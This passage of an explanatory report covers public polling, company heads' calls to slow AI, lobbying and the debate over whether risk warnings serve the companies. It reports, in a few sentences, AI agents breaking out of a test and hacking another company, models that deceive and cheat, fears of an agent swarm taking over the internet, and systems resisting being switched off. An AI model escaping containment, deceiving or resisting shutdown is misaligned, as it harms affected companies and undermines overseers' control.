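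The polls don't test the label either. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about "the leaders of AI companies", and YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question put to Americans in November, used "the leaders of major AI companies". Both phrases mention companies, and people might answer more warmly about "AI leaders", which could include professors.

### Worried, but suspicious of the people who warn

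Americans share much of the worry that AI company heads express. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47% must have given both answers, so people can distrust the leaders who warn about AI and still fear it.

Other polls from the same weeks had similar results. Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online over four days ending on September 20, with a margin of error of 3 points. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and that 55% thought slowing AI down was a good thing, while 13% thought it was a bad thing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18,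 found that most people worried about AI models harming people on their own, and that people tended not to expect companies to manage the technology responsibly by themselves. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, October 8, 2026) reported that 64% of respondents in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC thought AI was developing "too fast".

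The level of worry depends heavily on the question. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, in which 27% called human extinction from AI likely and only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Being "concerned" that something "could potentially" happen is a much weaker commitment than thinking it likely, which probably explains much of the gap between 27% and 73%. Timing may explain some of it, since OpenAI revealed later in the summer that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company.

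The timing of public concern gives only weak support to the idea that people believe the warnings despite the messengers. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news of the appeal for a slowdown. But 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, a rise no bigger than the margin of error. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Worry was also growing long before September 2026. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has risen from 37% in 2021 to 52%, according to Pew Research Center figures that Lahiri cites.

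People have many reasons to worry about AI besides what company heads say. CBS News found that those who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways, while age and party made little difference. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which was more worrying, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing it on their own. People in the larger group could easily count executives among those humans, so many may see the companies as part of the danger.

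People who don't trust company heads might trust someone else to tell them about the risks. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a survey by Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI and organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Between September 29 and October 5, 2025, the survey asked 2,000 American adults whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety. University researchers and international bodies came top, followed by researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five people trusted nobody, and the share rose to 30% among those who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, the people most open to a warning.

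The institute's position is a reason to treat these results with some care. Part of the questionnaire described advanced AI and said that critics warned of "significant risks" or "extreme risks". The descriptions also mentioned the benefits that supporters claim, but they could still have affected later answers. The ranking itself suits a campaign group less well than it might have, because researchers at non-profits came below those at universities.

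Bryson Gillette also tested people's knowledge by asking which of 16 things AI can already do. The 15% with the lowest scores trusted company executives and engineers on safety as much as they trusted researchers at universities and non-profits. They were also the only group whose first choice to decide how to develop advanced AI was technology companies. People with high scores preferred scientific organisations. If the word "leader" persuades anybody, it may be people like the low scorers, who may have little besides a speaker's rank to judge by. The survey combined executives with engineers, though, and some people may have been thinking of the engineers.

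An experiment could settle more than another poll. Researchers would randomly assign people to groups and give every group the same warning, attributed to an "AI leader" in one group, the head of an AI company in another and a university researcher in a third. A fourth group would read it with no name attached, to show how far the argument persuades by itself. Everyone would then say how dangerous they think AI is. Asking only about the speaker would not be enough, since people can evidently distrust a speaker and still agree with him.

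### Officials and cultural capture

A warning that most voters distrust can still persuade the few hundred people who write laws and regulations. These people meet company heads in person and depend on them for technical information, so they may judge them quite differently than the public does. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts in 17 interviews which channels the industry uses to influence AI policy in the United States. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy such as lobbying in 13, and cultural capture through status in seven.

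Cultural capture is influence that works through officials' respect for people in an industry or their sense of belonging to the same group. It requires no bribe or job offer. The legal scholar James Kwak developed the idea to help explain why American regulators were so lenient with banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Wei and colleagues divide it into group identity, relationship networks, and status. Status leads an official to give an opinion more weight because an eminent person holds it.

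The label "AI leader" most plausibly affects policy by making people believe the warning. A congressional aide who has to find witnesses for a hearing and can't judge the technical arguments may go by reputation, which the label summarizes. Deferring to someone who knows more is often sensible, but an observer can't tell it from being overawed. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think the industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, although many were uneasy about how much influence it had.

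The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Wei and colleagues found the experts through lists, web searches and personal referrals, and promised them anonymity. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, which probably made the criticism franker but left out the people who know what the companies are trying to do. Thirteen of the interviews were with people at American institutions, three with people at European Union think tanks and one with someone in Britain.

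Only two of the interviews were with people who had worked in government, one current and one former congressional staffer, so the evidence about officials' respect for status comes mostly from people who observe officials. This may not be a weakness, because an official who is overawed by a famous executive may not notice it or may not want to admit it. But the seven interviews show only that informed observers suspect the effect, and nobody measured it.

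The numbers are also counts of the interviews that mentioned a channel, and they don't measure how powerful the channel is. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels and asked which were most relevant to AI. The table would have made it easier to think of something as vague as status, but in ten interviews the experts didn't pick it.

Agenda-setting may have come up twice as often partly because it is easier to see. It also requires much less of the audience, since a senator who thought Amodei was exaggerating in September 2026 could still have spent the following week answering questions about a slowdown.

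## Where do company heads and safety advocates agree, and where do they oppose each other?

Company heads and independent researchers agreed in May 2023 that the danger from AI was real. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group in San Francisco. It said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio also signed, as did David Krueger, an academic who now wants all work on more powerful AI to stop.

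They could agree easily because the sentence proposed no remedy and committed no signatory to stop, delay or disclose anything. Proposals for action had already divided the same people. Two months earlier, Musk had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause, while Altman and Amodei had not. The pause never happened, and the letter had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

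### The 2025 call for a ban

In October 2025, the same institute called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* printed the text, which more than 50,000 people had signed by then.

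On the institute's behalf, Hardin (2026) announced the best-known names in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, including Bengio and Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Axios called these people "AI leaders" that year. None of the four men whom The New York Times called "AI leaders" in September 2026 was among those announced.

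The statement and the companies' usual practice place the burden of proof on different sides. Under the ban, nobody may build superintelligence until scientists and the public are satisfied, whereas in practice companies keep building unless they or a government find a reason to stop. Someone can accept the 2023 sentence and still prefer either rule, and much of the later argument is about which to choose.

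### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026) moved closer to the campaigners in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026, and gave two reasons. First, AI systems had begun to help build their successors (recursive self-improvement), which he thought had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

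He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.
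3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify that they are being kept.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that the co-founder wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily because passing laws takes time. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that it would not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

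He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models can deceive and cheat, and researchers can study how that happens. The models of 2023 were too weak for that. This is a good argument for slowing down, but it would also support a long stop at the present level. If current models are "an almost endless gold mine" of insight, as he called them, researchers could study them for years without a stronger one.

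### How the other company heads replied

Altman wrote that he agreed and that OpenAI intended to match the promise on evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right". NDTV included both replies in a round-up of comments from "AI leaders" that covered only Amodei, Altman and Musk. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also supported the proposal.

That round-up left out company heads who disagreed, but The Indian Express collected a wider range of replies. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed embedded evaluators and "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right", but warned against concentrating oversight in a handful of companies. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, was wary of "imposing things on everybody else" and preferred enforceable standards and independent testing.

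Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that companies already have strong reasons to make their systems safe. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same. Huang thought a company should slow down if it believed its own systems were becoming uncontrollable, but he rejected predictions of an AI apocalypse as having little scientific basis. While Huang was on stage at a conference, Donald Trump phoned him and told the audience that "the whole thing is a hoax."

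Zuckerberg's example works best when a company gives up little by being cautious. A company that delays one product loses some sales, but one that slows all its research could lose its place in the market. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the larger problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies might be better off slowing down together but each loses by doing it alone. If that is right, good intentions at Meta are not enough, and something like Amodei's second step is necessary. That step is unnecessary if Zuckerberg is right that safety is already good for business.

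### What the campaigners and critics want instead

Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that regulation would not be enough. He demanded an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development", meaning development of the most capable models. He and Amodei describe the danger in similar language, but Amodei wants stronger models to arrive later, while Krueger wants nobody to build them.

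Amodei (2026) explained his objection on November 30 in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he ever lost that belief.

Only the first of these reasons depends on what other countries do, and a moratorium that everyone obeyed would remove it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would, he and Krueger disagree mainly about whether China would join and keep its word. If not, their disagreement is about whether anybody knows how to build the technology safely, which a treaty with China would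 not settle.

Other critics worried more about who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially since Anthropic was winning the race. Jack Dorsey, the former head of Twitter, supported independent evaluation but opposed restrictions that would give the established laboratories control over the frontier.

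Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads a safety advocacy group, was harsher. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, he called the companies' talk "a way to sort of dissipate and redirect this political will". There is little sign that the will dissipated. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced development until federal rules exist. In NBC's exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Redirection is more plausible, and the best evidence for it is a bill that Anthropic circulated in October.

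Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in the same report that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from present dangers. Her example was the AI that armies already use to kill people. A moratorium on future models would do little about that, so campaigners like Krueger don't necessarily speak for critics like her.

| Demand | Who has made it |
|---|---|
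| Moratorium or ban | Krueger; Sanders and Casar; the signatories of the 2025 statement; Jacob Coxon, who asked for a pause |
| Coordinated pacing | Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis; Nadella, if a few companies don't control the oversight |
| Mandatory audits | Amodei and OpenAI, through federal law; Suleyman, through enforceable standards |
| Voluntary accords | Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29; Amodei, until there is a law |
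| No industry-wide slowdown | Zuckerberg, Huang and Trump |
| Priority for present harms | Shoker; Kak of the AI Now Institute |

Amodei appears in three rows of the table, and Meta and Nvidia signed the same voluntary accord as the companies that want a slowdown. Outside testing is the most widely shared demand, probably because it fits almost any view of the risk. People who want a ban can cite bad results to support one, and people who expect the models to be safe can hope the tests will prove it.

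### The staff in between

The July petition, "Pacing the Frontier", came from people who work for the companies and share many of the campaigners' fears. It had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later more than 1,300. The signers included Anthropic founders Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

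OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. In thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years. But the signatories asked for less than the headlines implied. They wanted governments to develop the means to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

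Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios, so it was not a revolt against management. The company's involvement improved the petition's chances of becoming policy, but a text acceptable to two rival companies and more than a thousand of their employees could hardly have demanded that anyone stop work.

Coxon did call for a pause, in a post on X announcing his resignation from Anthropic on September 9, so that "superhuman" systems would not escape their makers' control. Kokotajlo had advised him beforehand. The petition's signatories kept their jobs and their influence inside the companies, while Coxon gave up both and could say what he liked. His resignation shows that it is easy for company employees to become campaigners.

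The companies disagree among themselves too. In July, most of the industry's big names signed a letter defending open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. Anthropic did not sign, as Simon Willison noted, and published its own position three days later. It said it had never advocated banning such models, but it stressed the danger of misuse.

### What the companies did about actual laws

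A company head gives up very little by signing a statement, while a law can cost the company money and restrict what it does. An early test was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans, and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, fifteen months after Altman and Hassabis had signed the extinction statement. Anthropic first asked for changes that reduced the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill.

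California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower law that makes companies publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead. When New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act that December, both companies spoke in favour of it. Their support grew as the laws became milder, so it is hard to tell whether the companies had moved closer to the advocates' position.

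In 2025, during its court battle with Musk, OpenAI also subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project and Encode, a youth-led group that had campaigned for SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics, which is a reasonable question for a company he is suing. But a lawyer at Encode said that OpenAI had also demanded his private messages about SB 53, which would reveal much more about how a small group lobbies than about Musk's money. Even if OpenAI did not mean to intimidate anyone, answering a subpoena takes time and legal advice, a far heavier burden for a small nonprofit than for OpenAI.

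In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it wants in place before it builds stronger models, and dropped its pledge to pause if they were not ready. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Seven months later, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. The two decisions are consistent if he thinks Anthropic would achieve nothing by stopping alone. But when he wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to think AI could not be built safely, the company's written commitment to pause was weaker than it had been a year earlier.

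### How the industry influences rules

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by researchers at the University of Edinburgh, Trinity College Dublin and other universities, tries to map this kind of influence systematically. Birhane, Angius and colleagues first listed 27 mechanisms, in five categories, by which companies might bend regulation in their favour, including lobbying, hiring former officials and retaliating against critics. They then read 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and marked 249 passages that fitted a mechanism.

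University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes articles from the time of four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most frequent mechanisms of influence were attempts to shape the public story about AI and ways of evading or reinterpreting existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake.

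None of those stories is a warning about extinction. At the events in the study, the industry seems to have resisted rules mostly with ordinary business arguments, which suggests that frightening essays by company heads are not its main way of resisting them. All the articles predate the slowdown debate of 2026, so this may have changed.

The figure of 249 is also weak evidence of how much capture there is. Reporters write about lobbying because it is newsworthy, and Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture. Attempts to influence a law can also fail, and Carpenter and Moss's definition requires that the rules actually shift away from the public interest. The study treats "Big AI" as a single group, including Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, so it cannot show when the companies lobby against each other.

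### Money on both sides of the midterms

AI companies and their investors paid for both sides of the fight over AI in the 2026 congressional elections. Two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on campaigns, did most of the spending. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its funders include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic.

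The syndicated NDTV Profit report *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* described Public First's funders as Amodei "and other AI safety advocates". He was called an "AI leader" in September, and by November he was also being called a safety advocate. Both labels have some truth, but neither shows that he runs a company the candidates may have to regulate.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
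|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future won more often partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its most prominent success was the defeat in June of Alex Bores, the legislator behind New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI had spoken in favour of that law, but its president, Brockman, helped to fund the network, which spent $8 million against Bores. Brockman gave his own money, so this was not strictly an act of OpenAI. Its employees evidently saw a connection, because they protested so strongly that he withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

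The race also mobilised safety advocates, and the industry's money became a burden to some candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported before the vote that the AI super PACs were changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. Both networks largely stopped backing candidates directly in the general election, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler). The AI super PACs' biggest bet was on a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

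Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law. This is the clearest case of a company and the safety movement funding the same goal. But supporting stricter AI regulation is not the same as opposing big technology companies. In North Carolina, a Public First group spent more than $1.6 million to help a sitting Democrat, Valerie Foushee, beat a progressive challenger.

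### Anthropic's bill in October and its promises in November

Anthropic's draft of a federal law became public on October 16. It would have required leading developers to test their models, publish the results and submit to independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reported that the government would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a model. It could act only against a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

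The draft would also have overridden state rules on public risk disclosures, audits and incident reports. In June, Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported. The two positions are compatible only if the draft counts as a strong federal law, and many advocates thought it did not.

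Critics compared Anthropic's leaked draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from the summer by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) had reported in June that a safety group thought the pair's draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic's version had weaker enforcement and overrode more state law, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Mowshowitz suspected that Anthropic was more afraid of enforcement against itself than of a government unable to enforce anything. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as on the defensive.

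Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder at first, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading laboratories had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He also saw a respectable reason to limit emergency powers, since a president might abuse them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had grounds to worry about this, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. But the risk of abuse doesn't explain why the draft would have overridden the states.

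Amodei's November essay was much closer to what the advocates wanted. He proposed a five-part federal law, summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or deploying them internally. The government could block models that failed independent tests, and the law would require embedded evaluators. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. He now wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued.

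The thresholds shift some of the burden of proof onto the companies, as the signatories of the 2025 statement wanted, but the signatories wanted scientists and the public to decide when that burden had been met. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with Amodei on state laws and lawsuits but doubted that the audits would be effective. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI thought the waiting periods were too short and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Two researchers at Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, argued that nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

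Anthropic has also begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. Since mid-October, six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have had access similar to an employee's, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Anthropic is delaying the main training of its next model by six weeks, until January 2027, and will wait 14 days before using a new model's output to improve the abilities of later ones. These are real sacrifices for a company in a race, but 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest waiting period that Amodei wants the law to impose on everybody.

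By November, Bullock had lost patience with Anthropic. He liked the essay, but said the company "has to be judged on the basis of its actions", and that the only federal safety bill it had supported was its own October draft, which did none of what the essay described. He predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws, and proposed testing this by writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether the company publicly supports it. That test may come soon, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), though Trump could still veto whatever they pass.

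## Do companies gain by warning that their own product is dangerous?

When Amodei and Altman said in September 2026 that systems like theirs could endanger humanity, critics suspected that the warnings served their companies by advertising the product, distracting people from the harm it already does, or helping to bring in rules that shut out competitors. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that all of these explanations are "clearly false". That goes too far, because the evidence against some of them is much better than against others.

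### Three ways a warning could pay

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product and turns them into fears. He was mostly complaining about academics and journalists, who he thought were doing the industry's marketing for it. Critics now accuse company heads of doing the same thing on purpose. They argue that if people believe AI is capable enough to kill everyone, they will also believe it can do ordinary business tasks such as handling invoices.

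Michael Burry, the investor famous for predicting the 2008 American housing crash, called the warnings "hype and puffery", according to Goble (2026) in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a polemic against safety campaigners, argues that Anthropic's message can "help to hype a reportedly $2 trillion IPO" (its first sale of shares to the public). If warnings are advertising, we would expect companies to warn most when they need money, and other AI sellers to copy them.

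Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the angrier charge, that the warnings are a distraction, in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He compares AI companies with the cigarette makers whose executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence that smoking was harmful by continually asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about a catastrophe that hasn't happened so that the harm already under way looks small.

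Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making in Europe, and his main example is the European Union's AI Act. In 2023, the politicians negotiating the act were discussing problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. That September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the statement on extinction that Altman and Amodei had signed. Seconds later, she praised the voluntary rules the companies had designed in the United States.

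The Los Angeles Times reported that Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, thinks talk of future threats is more comfortable for Silicon Valley than talk of mass surveillance, hacking or data centres' effect on the environment. The editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" in the 2023 editorial that quoted Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute. *Big bang, low bar* quotes that line to dispute it. If these critics are right, hearing about extinction would make people worry less about present harms, or lead legislators to spend less time on them.

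The charge that AI companies use safety to keep out rivals comes mostly from investors and the American right. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, said AI companies were "creating a wall or a moat" before their stock market listings and using safety as the reason. Vice-President JD Vance said that so many companies begging the government for regulation felt like "a bit of a trojan horse", according to a column in the Hindustan Times. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

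A moat of this kind works through fixed costs. Suppose a law requires every developer to pay for safety audits that cost $50 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that brings in $100 million. The large company might gain overall, because it pays relatively little and loses a competitor. If companies want this advantage, we would expect them to lobby for strict rules that apply to small firms as well as large ones.

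Most of these critics have interests of their own, though that doesn't make them wrong. Sacks invests in technology, Burry disclosed bets against Nvidia and Palantir in 2025, and AlgorithmWatch exists to draw attention to present harms.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of The New York Times, so that only the content would differ. Each treatment group read five items, about either AI's threat to humanity, its current harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those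 outcomes were in the next ten years, or how much they would matter. Only the third experiment asked about all three.

The first experiment, in February 2024, involved 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans. Reading about extinction made participants think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not make them think AI less capable of causing immediate harm. That rating also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount that could be chance in the third. Whatever they had read, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

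One result does suggest a distraction effect. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some apparent effects by luck. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (0.051, where 0.05 or less would count). The third and largest experiment found no such drop. This is good evidence against a large effect, though a small one remains possible.

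The experiments measured public concern, not the attention of legislators. Survey respondents can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a committee with limited time has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction of individuals but leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

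The evidence about legislators is much weaker. Kayser-Bril relies on a doubtful order of events. He writes that von der Leyen pushed to water down much of the AI Act a few months after her speech, but the Commission's main proposal to delay and simplify it came in November 2025, more than two years later. European lawmakers evidently managed to deal with both kinds of risk in one law, since the Act passed in 2024 had rules against discrimination and a duty to label deepfakes, as well as duties for the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

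He also treats the March 2023 call for a moratorium as a trick, because none of the executives who signed it stopped work. That is a fair criticism of Musk, who launched his own AI company that year, but not of Altman or Amodei, who never signed. Talk of extinction could still influence which bill gets a hearing first or which expert a minister hires, and nobody could see that from the finished law.

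### Are people outside the companies just as worried?

Alexander first argues that AI experts with no ties to big companies are just as concerned as those with ties. If the companies had invented the danger to sell their products, we would not expect people with nothing to sell to believe in it.

His main evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In December 2024 it emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in leading AI conferences or journals, and it analysed 1,580 of the replies, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It asked the same general question as in 2023, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes: "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction". The question also covered any "similarly permanent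 and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a researcher could give a high probability without expecting anyone to die.

The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI.

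The AI Impacts numbers are less precise than they look. Only about a tenth of those invited replied. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that the share giving at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording. In 2024, researchers expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave 2098, and the survey team could not fully explain the gap. Katja Grace, who runs the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate the survey's methods because they misunderstand them. Even so, a 10% median is better read as "a serious possibility" than as a measurement.

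The survey also doesn't support Alexander's comparison. He claims that independent researchers are "just as concerned" as company researchers, but he gives a single figure for the whole sample instead of one for each group. He says that most respondents were academics with no company affiliation. According to the survey report, staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues the sample was drawn from. The result is useful evidence of worry outside the companies, but it can't show who worries more.

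Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, does compare the groups. He surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and asked how far they agreed with a series of statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages for the two most relevant statements were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
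| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People in industry were slightly less worried than academics, by 0.3 points, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the worry comes from company employees. But industry staff made up 16.3% of the sample, or 18 people at most, so the gap could easily be chance. They could also have worked for any firm that uses AI, so they don't represent OpenAI or Anthropic.

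Field thinks the disagreement comes from two views of AI. People who see it as a tool tend to believe they can switch it off if it misbehaves, while people who see it as an agent expect advanced systems to resist. The sceptics were also less familiar with the safety literature. About 63% of the whole sample were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

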